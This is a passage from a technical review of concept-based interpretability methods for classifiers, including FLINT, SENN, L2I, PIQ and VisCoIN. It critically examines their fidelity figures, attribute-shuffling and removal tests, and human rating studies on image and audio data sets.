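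Sarkar and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10. Without a decoder, each concept's top pictures lacked a common property, although the classifier became slightly more accurate. The two groups' agreement gives some support for the decoder, but both groups interpreted the example pictures themselves. A blind test would be easy to run. Raters could see an attribute's top pictures without knowing which model it came from, then pick out the new pictures that also activate it. If the decoder helps, they should do better on attributes trained with it.

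Even a consistent pattern may not be one that people have a word for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced SENN, ask for three properties in learned concepts:

- fidelity, by which they mean that the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input
- diversity, which lets a few concepts that don't overlap represent each input
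- grounding, which means that people can understand a concept immediately

SENN and FLINT both have penalties for the first two requirements. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the third, grounding, more subjective, and they address it by showing the training examples that activate each concept most strongly. Neither system has a loss that makes concepts understandable.

In one test, learned attributes produced clearer patterns than ACE, which extracts concepts from finished classifiers by cutting pictures into segments and grouping those that the network represents similarly. When Parekh and colleagues tried ACE on CIFAR-10, the groups mixed background with unrelated parts of objects. ACE didn't suit these small pictures and networks, but because it relies on a property of networks trained on ImageNet, the test is weak evidence of how well it works on the large photographs it was built for.

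### What the entropy terms add

Parekh and colleagues tested whether the entropy terms are useful alongside the $\ell_1$ penalty by training the QuickDraw system with and without them at several penalty strengths. The entropy terms shortened explanations by nearly one attribute on average, a considerable reduction given that QuickDraw explanations have only about two attributes at a threshold of 0.2.

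The entropy terms must have changed the relative sizes of the contributions. Scaling up all the attributes lowers their entropy but leaves the relevance scores unchanged, so it can't explain the gain.

The cost in fidelity is small:

| Strength of the $\ell_1$ term $\eta$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity without entropy terms | 92.7% | 90.4% | 91.2% | 84.2% |
| Fidelity with entropy terms | 91.2% | 90.7% | 90.8% | 82.9% |

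The average loss is 0.7 points. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 5 causes a loss of over 8 points with or without the entropy terms, so a stronger $\ell_1$ penalty is a poor substitute for them. But the entropy terms also carry a risk, so Parekh and colleagues kept the terms' weight low for ResNet18, whose late layers easily push attributes towards belonging to a single class.

Conciseness also varies when the losses themselves do not change. On CIFAR-10, Parekh and colleagues varied the epoch at which training starts to use the output-fidelity loss, and added the conciseness loss one epoch later. Starting anywhere from epoch 3 to epoch 14 of 25 gave between 1.9 and 2.6 attributes per explanation, with no clear trend. A difference of one attribute between two runs would therefore not mean much. The entropy result is more convincing because it held across several $\ell_1$ strengths.

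With the latest start in that experiment, the output-fidelity loss began at epoch 24 and was active for only the last two epochs. Fidelity still reached 86.3%, compared with 93.5% for the normal schedule, but explanations had 4.5 attributes instead of 2.6. An interpreter can evidently learn to match most of the classifier's predictions very quickly, using attributes previously trained mainly to reconstruct the image, but it takes longer to learn to give short explanations.

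### Shuffling the attributes

SENN is the method most similar to FLINT in these experiments, since it also predicts from a weighted sum of learned concepts. Its explanations are much longer. At low relevance thresholds, most of SENN's concepts count as relevant to a typical image, even though its $\ell_1$ penalty was 2.56 times as strong as FLINT's.

Parekh and colleagues then asked how much each system's prediction depends on its attributes. For every test picture, they shuffled the attribute values, so that the activation of one attribute might end up in the place of another, and left the weights alone. They report the fall in accuracy. Subtracting it from the original accuracy gives the figures after shuffling:

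| Data set | FLINT's interpreter | After shuffling | SENN | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.3% | 10.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 86.8% | 10.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.0% | 9.6% | 77.8% | 60.3% |
| QuickDraw | 85.4% | 10.5% | 85.5% | 85.2% |

FLINT's interpreter loses 74 to 88 points and drops to random guessing on all four data sets, while SENN loses 0.3 to 17.5 points.

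The SENN result is a serious problem for its explanations. SENN computes its concepts with one network and their weights with another, and both networks take the whole image as input. Suppose two concepts have the values 0.9 and 0.1, and the second network returns the weights $(2, 2)$ for "car" and $(-1, -1)$ for "truck". The scores are 2 and −1. Swapping the concept values leaves both scores unchanged, but the explanation now attributes most of the "car" score to the other concept. The weight network alone determines the choice of "car" here.

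To keep the weights stable, SENN's training penalizes weights that change quickly between similar pictures. This doesn't rule the problem out, because using one set of weights for all cars and another for all trucks satisfies the penalty almost everywhere.

One proposed remedy is to balance the two networks, but the shuffling results suggest that this is not enough. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately put most of SENN's capacity into the weight network, whereas *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (2024) recommends similar complexity for both, to avoid degenerate concepts. SENN's two networks for MNIST have the same convolutional layers and differ only in the size of the last layer, yet they lost just half a point under shuffling. The much less balanced design for colour photographs lost 17.5 points on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on QuickDraw.

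FLINT's large drop in accuracy when its attributes are shuffled doesn't show whether an attribute represents wheels or just the class "car". Because FLINT's weights are fixed, shuffling the attributes was bound to reduce accuracy sharply. Ten attributes that merely repeated the class label would do just as badly. With one active attribute per picture, a random shuffle would leave it in the right place one time in ten, for an accuracy of 10%.

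The shuffling test also concerns only FLINT's interpreter. The classifier doesn't use the attributes to compute its predictions, so shuffling them would not change any of its decisions. The test is more informative for SENN, where the same model produces both the prediction and the explanation.

Sarkar and colleagues ran a related test on SENN and their own design. They scaled each concept between 0 and 1, set all concepts above a threshold to zero, and predicted the class from the remaining concepts.

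| Data set | SENN | After zeroing | Sarkar and colleagues' design | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 66.6% | 90.9% | 43.2% |
| ImageNet | 58.6% | 43.9% | 59.7% | 34.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 76.4% | 61.4% | 79.3% | 37.6% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 58.8% | 47.2% | 61.5% | 34.4% |

SENN again depends less on its concepts than a design with fixed weights does, though it still uses them. The comparison is rough, because the same threshold may switch off many concepts in one model and few in another. Parekh and colleagues use a better control in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*. They switch off the concepts named in the explanation and compare the effect with that of switching off the same number at random. If the named concepts are the important ones, switching them off should do more damage.

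### Whether people understand the attributes

To study what the attributes mean to people, which the shuffling test does not measure, Parekh and colleagues surveyed 20 people about ten of the 24 QuickDraw attributes. For each class to which an attribute was relevant, respondents saw the three sketches that most activated the attribute, the same sketches after activation maximisation, and a written description of the attribute. They then rated how far they agreed that the enhanced patterns matched the description.

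Four of the ten descriptions were deliberately wrong. Most of these named some other part or feature of the class shown, so respondents could not reject them just by noticing that the description was about the wrong animal. With 20 respondents, the percentages correspond to these numbers of answers:

| Description | Agreed | Didn't know | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (6 attributes, 120 answers) | 93 (77.5%) | 12 (10.0%) | 15 (12.5%) |
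| Wrong (4 attributes, 80 answers) | 7 (8.8%) | 6 (7.5%) | 67 (83.7%) |

Including wrong descriptions makes this survey better than one that only asks whether an explanation seems reasonable, because people who tend to agree with whatever they read would have accepted both the fitting and the wrong descriptions. The respondents clearly looked at the patterns, which were distinct enough for them to tell a fitting description from a misleading one.

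Parekh and colleagues conclude from their survey that people can understand the concepts in FLINT's attributes, but the survey doesn't show that people can do so without an expert to name those concepts. The researchers had already studied the attributes, worked out what each might represent and written the descriptions. Recognising that "curved strokes around the ears" fits a picture is much easier than looking at the picture and coming up with the phrase.

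The choice of respondents and attributes further limits the study's findings. At least 16 of the 20 respondents had a master's degree or higher in a field close to computer science, electrical engineering or statistics, and 17 were between 24 and 31 years old. Other users might find the enhanced sketches harder to read. The researchers also selected the ten attributes, and the 200 answers about them are weak evidence about the other 14. If they picked attributes they could describe easily, the full set would probably score lower.

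Respondents also compared the description with the enhanced pictures, not with the attribute's behaviour on new sketches. A description could fit all the pictures shown for an attribute and still be wrong about when the attribute is active. A stronger test would have people write their own descriptions from the pictures, then have others use those descriptions to predict which new sketches activate the attribute. Accurate predictions would show that the attribute has a meaning people can discover and explain to others.

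Some ways of checking a learned concept's name rely less on a person's impression of a few pictures. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) measures whether a learned concept tends to be relevant to the same predictions as a concept that people have defined. It compared the five concepts of a SENN for MNIST with "loop", "vertical line", "horizontal line" and "curvature". One SENN concept corresponded well to "loop", while two were not well covered by any of the four. A person still has to propose the candidate concepts, but a poor match shows up as a low correlation, whereas someone looking at pictures might settle for the nearest word.

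Knowing what an attribute means is also only a step towards understanding the classifier. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2022), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, point out that surprisingly little research tests whether explanations improve people's understanding of a model. In their study, participants interacted with models trained to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. A similar study of FLINT could give people the attributes for a sketch and ask them what the classifier will predict, or which strokes to change to alter its prediction.

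## Interpreters whose attributes can be heard or seen

FLINT's attributes are numbers without names, and a person can interpret them only after searching for inputs that activate them strongly. This search works poorly for sound. In the L2I paper, Parekh and colleagues ran it for 1,500 steps on noisy recordings, and the results kept most of the noise and did not resemble any recognisable sound. They also tried a heat map, which marks the important parts of the input, and played back only those parts. The map was too smooth to separate the signal from the noise.

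FLINT's decoder mainly shapes the attributes during training. In the later interpreters L2I, PIQ and VisCoIN, the decoder produces the explanation by turning the hidden layers into sound or images.

### Sound patterns learned in advance

L2I works on a spectrogram $X$, a table with a row for each frequency band and a column for each moment in time, about 12 milliseconds apart. Each entry records how loud that frequency is at that moment. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

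$$X \approx WH$$

Each column of $W$ is a component, a fixed pattern of frequencies. Each row of $H$ gives the loudness of one component over time. Neither table contains negative numbers, so components cannot cancel each other out. This tends to divide a recording into its parts.

Suppose a recording has three frequency bands and two components. From the lowest band to the highest, the pattern for a dog's bark is $(3, 1, 0)$ and the pattern for an alarm is $(0, 1, 2)$.

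| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of "bark" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Activation of "alarm" | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Low frequencies | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Middle frequencies | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| High frequencies | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The dog barks in the first frame, the alarm rings in the second, and the two overlap in the third.

Before training the interpreter, L2I learns $W$ from the training recordings by minimising the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of $H$. Each pattern must have length 1 (the example ignores this), because otherwise making the patterns louder and the activations smaller would reduce the penalty.

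The dictionary for ESC-50, a set of 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes, has 100 components. Real components are therefore less specific than "bark" and "alarm". Each component is a single spectrum, so it takes several in sequence to represent a siren that rises in pitch.

The second data set, SONYC-UST, comes from street sensors in New York, and ordinary NMF used many of its components for background noise. Parekh and colleagues therefore first learned ten noise components from recordings without any labelled sound. They held these fixed while learning ten more for each of the eight classes, and kept only the 80 class components, some of which still sounded like noise.

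### From hidden layers to an audible explanation

The L2I interpreter reads the last three of the classifier's six convolutional blocks. A small network turns their outputs into a table of activations $H(x)$, with a row for each component and a column for each time frame. The activations have two uses. Multiplied by the fixed dictionary $W$, they must rebuild the spectrogram. They must also reproduce the classifier's output, through a step called attention pooling, which takes a weighted sum over time, $z = H(x)\,a$, and a linear layer that turns $z$ into class probabilities $g(x)$. Training minimises

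$$\sum_x \Bigl[-f(x)^\top \log g(x) + \alpha\,\|X - W H(x)\|^2 + \beta\,\|H(x)\|_1\Bigr]$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's output. On ESC-50 and SONYC-UST, $\alpha$ was 10 and $\beta$ was 0.8. SONYC-UST recordings can have several labels at once, so there the first term treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

In the example, let the attention weights for the three frames be $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$. The pooled activations are then 0.9 for "bark" and 1.9 for "alarm". If the linear layer's weights for the class "alarm" are 0.4 and 2, the contributions are 0.36 and 3.8. L2I computes relevance scores as FLINT does, so the scores are 0.09 for "bark" and 1 for "alarm". With a threshold of 0.1, the explanation contains only the alarm component.

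To make the explanation audible, L2I gives each component its share of the original spectrogram:

$$X_k = \frac{w_k h_k}{WH} \odot X$$

The division and multiplication apply to each entry separately. In the third frame, the alarm accounts for 2 of the 3 units that the model predicts in the middle band. If the recording has 3.6 units there, L2I assigns two thirds of them, or 2.4, to the alarm. L2I then adds the selected components and converts the result back to sound, using the timing information (phase) of the original recording.

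The explanation is therefore a filtered version of the input and cannot contain a sound that was not in the recording. This makes it easy to follow, but a wrong selection of components also sounds like a real part of the recording.

On one part of ESC-50, the interpreter predicted the same class as the classifier for 65.5% of clips when it used three blocks, 57.8% when it used only the last one, and 34.5% when it used the input itself. On SONYC-UST, raising $\alpha$, the weight on reconstruction, from 10 to 100 cut the reconstruction error only from 0.028 to 0.027 but lowered agreement with the classifier from 0.900 to 0.612, where 1 is perfect. These figures come from single training runs.

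### Do the activations measure only sound?

Results in *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* cast doubt on whether an alarm component's activation measures how much of that pattern the recording contains, which a user who hears the component will probably assume. A linear classifier that used ordinary NMF activations, averaged over time, got 39.4% of ESC-50 clips right. Adjusting the dictionary for classification raised this to 46.7%. The post-hoc L2I interpreter also applies a linear layer to activations, but it got 65.4% right.

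Attention pooling may explain some of the difference, because it can favour the most informative moments. But the gap is large, and L2I computes its activations from the late layers of a network that already separates the classes. The reconstruction term is only a penalty, so the interpreter can adjust an activation slightly to encode the class while adding little reconstruction error. The sound of each component is fixed, but its activation may reflect the predicted class as well as the component's loudness.

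The same paper's by-design version, in which the interpreter makes the final prediction, got 70.1% right on ESC-50, while the original classifier got 82.5%. The gap was much smaller on OpenMIC-2018, a set of 20,000 music clips covering 20 instruments, where the by-design version used a dictionary of 300 components and scored 0.825 to the classifier's 0.831. How much performance is lost by predicting from audible components therefore seems to depend heavily on the task.

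### Removing the selected components

L2I's explanations can be tested on the classifier itself. Parekh and colleagues subtracted the selected components from the spectrogram, converted what remained back to sound, and ran the classifier on it. They recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Because the subtraction can leave artefacts with unpredictable effects, they reported the median:

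| Components removed (ESC-50) | Median fall in probability |
|---|---|
| Relevance above 0.9 | 0.002 |
| Relevance above 0.7 | 0.004 |
| Relevance above 0.5 | 0.012 |
| Relevance above 0.3 | 0.040 |
| Relevance above 0.1 | 0.113 |
| Random components, as many as at 0.1 | below 0.0001 |

Removing every component with a relevance above 0.1 lowers the probability by only 11 percentage points in the median clip, and removing just the most relevant components hardly changes it. One possible reason is that many of the 100 components overlap in frequency, so the remaining ones keep part of the sound that the classifier uses.

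The random baseline is also easy to beat because it matches the explanation in the number of components removed, but not in the amount of sound. The $\ell_1$ penalty pushes unneeded activations towards zero, so most randomly chosen components may be nearly silent in a given clip. A better control would remove random components until the recording had lost as much energy as it does when the selected ones are removed. The current test shows that the selected components affect the classifier's output, but not that they affect it more than other equally loud components would.

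### Noisy recordings and human listeners

Parekh and colleagues also corrupted ESC-50 test clips, either with white noise as powerful as the recording (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels) or with a clip from another class. They did not retrain the interpreter. In one mixture of a barking dog and a crying baby, the classifier predicted "dog", and the explanation was almost entirely the dog, with a faint trace of the baby near the end. In another example, the explanation for "rooster" contained almost none of the added noise.

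These are individual examples, with no score for the whole test set. Parekh and colleagues take the rooster example as a strong indication that the classifier relied on the rooster and not the noise. That conclusion seems too strong, because NMF is a common method of removing noise, and components that match a rooster's frequencies will leave out most of the white noise whatever the classifier relied on. A more convincing test would train a classifier to depend on a particular background hiss and check whether the hiss can be heard in the explanation.

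The classifier mislabelled a clip of a crying baby as "car horn", and the explanation sounded similar to a car horn. An explanation like this could help a user understand the error, since it isolates the part of the cry that resembles a horn.

In a listening study on SONYC-UST, fifteen people each heard ten recordings from a pool of 36, with explanations from L2I and SLIME, a version of LIME for audio. They rated from 0 to 100 how well each explanation matched the part of the recording that belonged to the predicted class. They preferred L2I for music (p < 0.005), dogs (p < 0.05) and, less clearly, alert signals (p < 0.1). They preferred SLIME for machinery impacts (p < 0.05) and had no clear preference between the two methods for the other classes.

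SLIME divided each ten-second recording into 20 half-second pieces and played at most five. It could not separate simultaneous sounds, which may be why it did worse on music with street noise behind it. Cutting out the right half-second works well for a machinery impact because the sound is short. The study had 150 pairs of ratings across seven classes, too few to settle whether the weaker preferences are real.

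The study used only recordings in which the predicted class was correct and audible, and its question favours explanations that isolate the whole sound. If a classifier recognised a dog from only the sharp start of each bark, an explanation that played only those starts would be more accurate but would probably get a lower rating. Parekh and colleagues caution that a classifier may use only part of a sound, and that an explanation's understandability is a poor indicator of its faithfulness.

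### A separate codebook for each class

*Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization* (Paissan, Subakan and Ravanelli, 2023) replaces the dictionary of sounds with a learned codebook. Its method, PIQ, produces a mask that marks part of the input. A small adapter network first converts the classifier's hidden activations into a vector for each position in a coarse grid. PIQ then replaces each vector with the nearest codebook entry, and a decoder turns these entries into the mask.

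Each class has its own section of the codebook, and PIQ searches only the section for the predicted class. Suppose the classifier predicts the digit 3, whose section has the entries $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the vector at one position is $(0.9, 0.2)$. PIQ chooses $(1, 0)$. If the classifier had predicted 8, whose section had the entries $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, -1)$, PIQ would choose $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the decoder would draw something different even though the hidden activations were the same.

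For the digits, the codebook has 256 entries and the grid has 16 positions. An explanation amounts to 16 choices among about 25 of the entries, or at most about 75 bits, compared with 784 for a black-and-white picture of 28×28 pixels. This limit forces PIQ to discard most details, including a second digit drawn over the first.

PIQ's training loss is

$$d(x_{\text{int}}, x_{\text{target}}) + \|h - \mathrm{sg}(e)\|^2 + \|\mathrm{sg}(h) - e\|^2$$

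where $h$ is the adapter's output, $e$ is the chosen codebook entry, and $\mathrm{sg}$ tells training to treat a quantity as constant. The last two terms pull the adapter's output and the codebook entries towards each other. The first compares the mask with a target. For digits, the target is the picture itself. For sound, it is the set of spectrogram entries above 35% of the loudest one. For photographs, it is an outline of the object from Segment Anything, a general image segmentation model.

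None of these terms compares an interpreter's prediction with the classifier's. The classifier contributes its hidden activations and the predicted class, but the training target does not depend on which parts of the input the classifier used. If it recognises canoes by the surrounding water, the target still outlines the boat. For photographs, training therefore rewards PIQ for producing the same outlines as a segmentation model, although Paissan and colleagues argue that PIQ does not solve a segmentation task because it starts from the classifier's representations. Choosing the codebook section for a digit that is not in the picture would help show how much of the drawing comes from the predicted label alone.

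People liked the results. Paissan and colleagues overlaid pairs of pictures and asked people to rate each method's explanations from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Each person gave one rating for a grid of 16 pictures. The L2I column refers to the researchers' own adaptation of L2I to images.

| Pictures | Raters | PIQ | L2I | LIME | VIBI | FLINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits (first batch) | 23 | 4.04 | 2.40 | 2.00 | 1.77 | 1.00 |
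| Two items of clothing | 16 | 4.87 | 3.18 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.12 |
| Digit over clothing | 22 | 4.78 | 2.18 | 3.23 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Two sketches, equally strong | 20 | 2.60 | – | 2.35 | – | – |
| Two sketches, 70% and 30% | 20 | 3.55 | – | 3.00 | – | – |

PIQ's lead is large for digits and clothing but small for sketches. Its training targets for digits are whole, clean digits, so it produces pictures that people find clear. FLINT was at a particular disadvantage because a single overlay omits most of its explanation, which consists of several attributes that a person has to study across many pictures.

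Another study compared PIQ with GradCAM, a gradient-based heat-map method, on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The 23 participants rated PIQ 3.63 on average and GradCAM 2.53. They then had to name the class from the explanation alone, and were right 86.1% of the time with PIQ and 88.0% with GradCAM, a difference of only about four answers if everyone judged all ten classes. Participants therefore rated PIQ much higher but did not recognize classes better with it. Paissan and colleagues attribute this to PIQ removing more of the background, which would otherwise have helped people guess. The background may also have helped the classifier, in which case removing it makes the explanation less complete.

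PIQ did worst, relative to GradCAM, on "paddle" and "bathing cap". Some of the training targets for paddles did not contain a paddle, and some for bathing caps included other parts of the body. Errors in the segmentation model can therefore appear in the explanations even when the classifier works correctly.

In a study with eight sound mixtures, 22 listeners also rated PIQ's explanations above L2I's on average. Four of the mixtures came from L2I's website.

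### Drawing attributes with an image generator

PIQ's masks show where to look but do not identify a reusable concept. VisCoIN (Parekh et al., 2024) keeps FLINT's learned attributes but visualizes them differently, using a pretrained image generator as its decoder. The generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic picture.

VisCoIN keeps both the classifier $f$ and the generator $G$ fixed. It computes the attributes $\Phi(x)$ and predicts the class from them in much the same way as FLINT. A new part, the concept translator $\Omega$, converts the attributes into a latent vector, so the reconstructed picture is

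$$\tilde x = G(\Omega(\Phi(x)))$$

In its simplest form, the translator is a single linear layer, and each attribute corresponds to a direction in the generator's latent space. If an attribute has an activation of 0.5 and the direction $(2, -1)$, multiplying the activation by 4 raises it by 1.5 and moves the latent vector by $1.5 \times (2, -1) = (3, -1.5)$. The generator then draws the altered picture, which a user can compare with the unaltered reconstruction to see what the attribute controls. Generating the altered picture takes one forward pass, whereas FLINT's search took 1,000 optimisation steps for each picture in the same experiments.

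Training includes a term that matches the classifier's output, an $\ell_1$ penalty on the attributes, and this reconstruction loss:

$$\|\tilde x - x\|_2^2 + \|\tilde x - x\|_1 + \beta\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(\tilde x, x) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(f(\tilde x), f(x)\bigr)$$

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, using the features of another trained network. It tolerates small shifts in position that would cause a large pixel error. The last term penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs for the reconstruction and the original, which trains the generator to include the details that matter for the class. Raising $\gamma$ makes the attributes matter more in removal tests but makes the reconstructions look less like the originals.

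On the bird photographs of CUB-200, one attribute enlarged a red eye, a distinctive feature of the bronzed cowbird. The pictures for other attributes were less clear. One attribute learned from faces changed both squinting eyes and a beard, so a user could not tell which mattered. Parekh and colleagues also found that very large activations produce unreliable pictures, and they recommend multiplying activations by at most 3 or 4.

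The generator can only produce pictures like those it was trained on. If a classifier responds to a watermark or a camera artefact that the generator cannot produce, the picture will show something else or nothing. A new subject also needs a suitable generator. Adapting one to birds took 21 hours on a single GPU, even when starting from a network already trained on ImageNet.

The reconstructions also contain information that does not come from the attributes. The attributes alone could not reproduce pictures well enough, so VisCoIN computes a second, unrestricted set of numbers from the hidden layers. With the main generator, these numbers control 5 of the 14 latent vectors that determine a picture. The numbers stay the same when a user changes an attribute, so the visible change comes from the attribute. But a good reconstruction is not evidence that the attributes describe the picture well.

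To test whether the relevant attributes matter, Parekh and colleagues set those with relevance above 0.1 to zero, generated a new picture and measured how far the interpreter's probability for the predicted class fell. The median fall was 0.251 for birds, compared with 0.034 for randomly chosen attributes. For car models, the figures were 0.161 and 0.035. Unlike the L2I test, this one gives no direct evidence about the target classifier, because it measures the interpreter's probability.

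FLINT's median fall on birds was 0.004, but this comparison is misleading. FLINT's interpreter recognised the species in only 4.5% of its own reconstructions, so the probability was usually close to zero already and could barely fall. VisCoIN's interpreter recognised the species in 58% of its reconstructions, compared with 79.4% of the original photographs. The reconstruction a user examines can therefore lead to a different prediction from the photograph it is supposed to explain.

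The main experiments measure readability with a network instead of human raters. For each attribute, Parekh and colleagues generated pictures with the attribute switched off and pictures with it at twice its highest activation, then trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier was right on 85.0% of new bird pictures, compared with 72.6% for FLINT and 50% for guessing. An attribute that always changes the same two features would also score highly. With another generator, the average on faces was 93.8%, although one of the attributes controlled both smiling and long hair.

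Parekh and colleagues leave for future work a study in which people compare such pictures with written descriptions of the same concepts. They argue that pictures would still be useful alongside text because some systems that use a language model to write descriptions include concepts nobody can see, such as "loyal" for a dog.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers have applied to language models and to image networks, also learn a set of features from hidden layers. Their training aim is different from that of FLINT, L2I and VisCoIN. A typical sparse autoencoder takes a vector of hidden activations $h$, encodes it as a longer vector $a$ with few non-zero entries, and minimises

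$$\|h - Da\|^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$$

where $D$ is a learned dictionary. The classifier's output does not appear in this loss, and neither does the original picture. A feature can therefore help to reconstruct the hidden layer without having any effect on the prediction, and the autoencoder has no prediction of its own to compare with the classifier's. To measure agreement, researchers can put the reconstructed activations $Da$ back into the network in place of $h$, run the remaining layers and check whether the predicted class changes. This tests the classifier's own later layers, whereas L2I and VisCoIN replace those layers with an interpreter trained to imitate the result.

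## Fidelity measured side by side

FLINT reproduces the target classifier's predictions more often than VIBI in every comparison in the FLINT and L2I papers. Its lead ranges from about 2 percentage points on handwritten digits to 46 on environmental sounds. But much of this lead probably comes from FLINT's access to the classifier's hidden layers, which VIBI lacks, rather than from its attributes.

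### Pictures

In the most direct comparison, FLINT's developers trained both interpreters on the outputs of the same frozen classifiers, so neither interpreter could change the network it had to explain. All figures are percentages.

| Data set | Classifier accuracy | VIBI fidelity | FLINT fidelity | FLINT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 | 95.8 | 98.6 | 2.8 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.4 | 88.4 | 92.8 | 4.4 |
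| QuickDraw | 85.3 | 78.0 | 90.5 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7 | 64.2 | 89.1 | 24.9 |

The reported margins are half a point or less, so chance does not explain the lead.

Someone who labelled every picture correctly would agree with the classifier as often as the classifier is right, so the accuracy column gives a baseline for fidelity. On CIFAR-10, that person would reach 84.7% without knowing anything about the network. VIBI falls below the baseline on all four data sets. FLINT exceeds it on three, which is possible only if it repeats some of the classifier's mistakes.

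Parekh and colleagues also tested VIBI and LIME on the classifiers they had trained jointly with FLINT. These figures are averages over four runs:

| Data set | LIME | VIBI | FLINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.6 | 96.6 | 98.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 67.3 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| QuickDraw | 76.3 | 78.6 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.5 | 65.5 | 93.2 |

VIBI's fidelity is at most 1.3 points higher on the jointly trained classifiers than on the frozen ones, which is little evidence that joint training made the classifiers easier for any method to imitate. FLINT's fidelity is 4.1 points higher with joint training than post hoc on CIFAR-10, 1.3 points lower on FashionMNIST and almost unchanged on the other two datasets. The CIFAR-10 gain may not come from joint training itself, because the post-hoc version's loss weighted output fidelity only half as much.

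On CIFAR-10, the jointly trained classifier misclassifies 15.5% of images, and FLINT's interpreter disagrees with it on only 6.8%. Even if every disagreement were on an image the classifier got wrong, the interpreter would still repeat 56% of the classifier's errors. It has therefore learned something about this network as well as the task.

LIME's 31.5% is harder to interpret, because each of its linear models only has to approximate the classifier near one image. Here LIME could use 40 chunks of 2×2 pixels, half the area VIBI could use.

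FLINT's developers also tested two data sets with many more classes, running each experiment once and leaving out VIBI. Under top-5 fidelity, the interpreter matches the classifier if the classifier's predicted class is among the interpreter's five highest-scoring classes.

| Data set | Classes | Classifier accuracy | Interpreter accuracy | Top-1 fidelity | Top-5 fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
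| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.8 | 69.9 | 85.2 | 97.3 |
| CUB-200 | 200 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 80.0 | 96.7 |

On the bird photographs, the interpreter is only 2.3 points less accurate than the classifier, but it predicts a different species for one in five. When their predictions differ, the interpreter usually still ranks the classifier's species near the top.

On QuickDraw, the interpreter ranks the classifier's predicted class in its top two for 94.7% of sketches and in its top three for 96.9%. The worst failures are the 141 test sketches (0.7%) that the classifier gets right but whose class is missing from the interpreter's top three. Among the apples that only the classifier recognised, FLINT's developers found three sketches that did not resemble apples. The classifier had learned to recognise unusual drawings that the interpreter could not account for. An average fidelity above 90% can hide such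 cases, and users may particularly want an explanation for them.

### Sounds

Parekh and colleagues compared L2I with FLINT and VIBI on two audio data sets, and *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* added a third. The comparisons include two versions of L2I. One combines each component's activations over time by attention, and the other takes their maximum.

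| System | ESC-50 top-1 (%) | ESC-50 top-3 (%) | ESC-50 top-5 (%) | SONYC-UST macro-AUPRC | SONYC-UST micro-AUPRC | OpenMIC-2018 weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2I, attention | 65.7 | 81.8 | 88.2 | 0.909 | 0.917 | 0.920 |
| L2I, maximum | 73.3 | 87.8 | 92.7 | 0.866 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| FLINT | 73.5 | 89.1 | 93.4 | 0.816 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| VIBI | 27.7 | 45.4 | 53.0 | 0.608 | 0.575 | 0.581 |

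Each ESC-50 clip has one class, so ordinary fidelity applies. Recordings in the other two data sets can have several labels, so the researchers treat the classifier's output as the correct answer and score the interpreter against it.

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the fraction of the interpreter's detections that the classifier also makes, and recall is the fraction of the classifier's detections that the interpreter also makes. Suppose the classifier detects a dog in two of five clips, and the interpreter ranks those two first and third. Accepting only the top clip gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. Accepting the top three gives a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1. The area is roughly the average of the two precisions, or 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1.

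Macro-AUPRC averages over classes, while micro-AUPRC pools all decisions and so gives common classes more weight. The macro figures leave out one class, "non-machinery impact", because the classifier detected it in only one test recording. VIBI's 0.608 does not mean 60.8% agreement, because over many recordings a random ranking scores about as high as the share of recordings in which the classifier detects the class.

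F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. The OpenMIC-2018 score computes F1 separately for the presence and absence of each instrument, weights the two by how often they occur, and averages the results over the 20 instruments. If the classifier detects a violin in 40% of clips, an interpreter that always outputs "absent" scores 0 for presence and 0.75 for absence, for a weighted score of 0.45, which makes VIBI's 0.581 unimpressive.

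VIBI comes last in every column, but the order of L2I and FLINT is less certain. FLINT scores highest on ESC-50, though its top-1 lead over L2I with maximum pooling is only 0.2 points and both scores have a standard deviation of 2.3. L2I with attention leads on the other two data sets. Changing how L2I pools its activations changes its ESC-50 score by 7.6 points, nearly as much as the gap between the attention version and FLINT.

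### Two comparisons that measure something else

Paissan and colleagues tested VIBI and FLINT independently of either method's developers, but with a different measure. Their fidelity-to-input score measures whether the target classifier still predicts the same class when given the explanation itself as input. Vo and colleagues' post-hoc accuracy is a similar measure for text.

| Method | MNIST (%) | FashionMNIST (%) | QuickDraw (%) |
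|---|---|---|---|
| PIQ | 98.0 | 81.3 | 60.9 |
| L2I, adapted to images | 96.6 | 68.3 | 26.0 |
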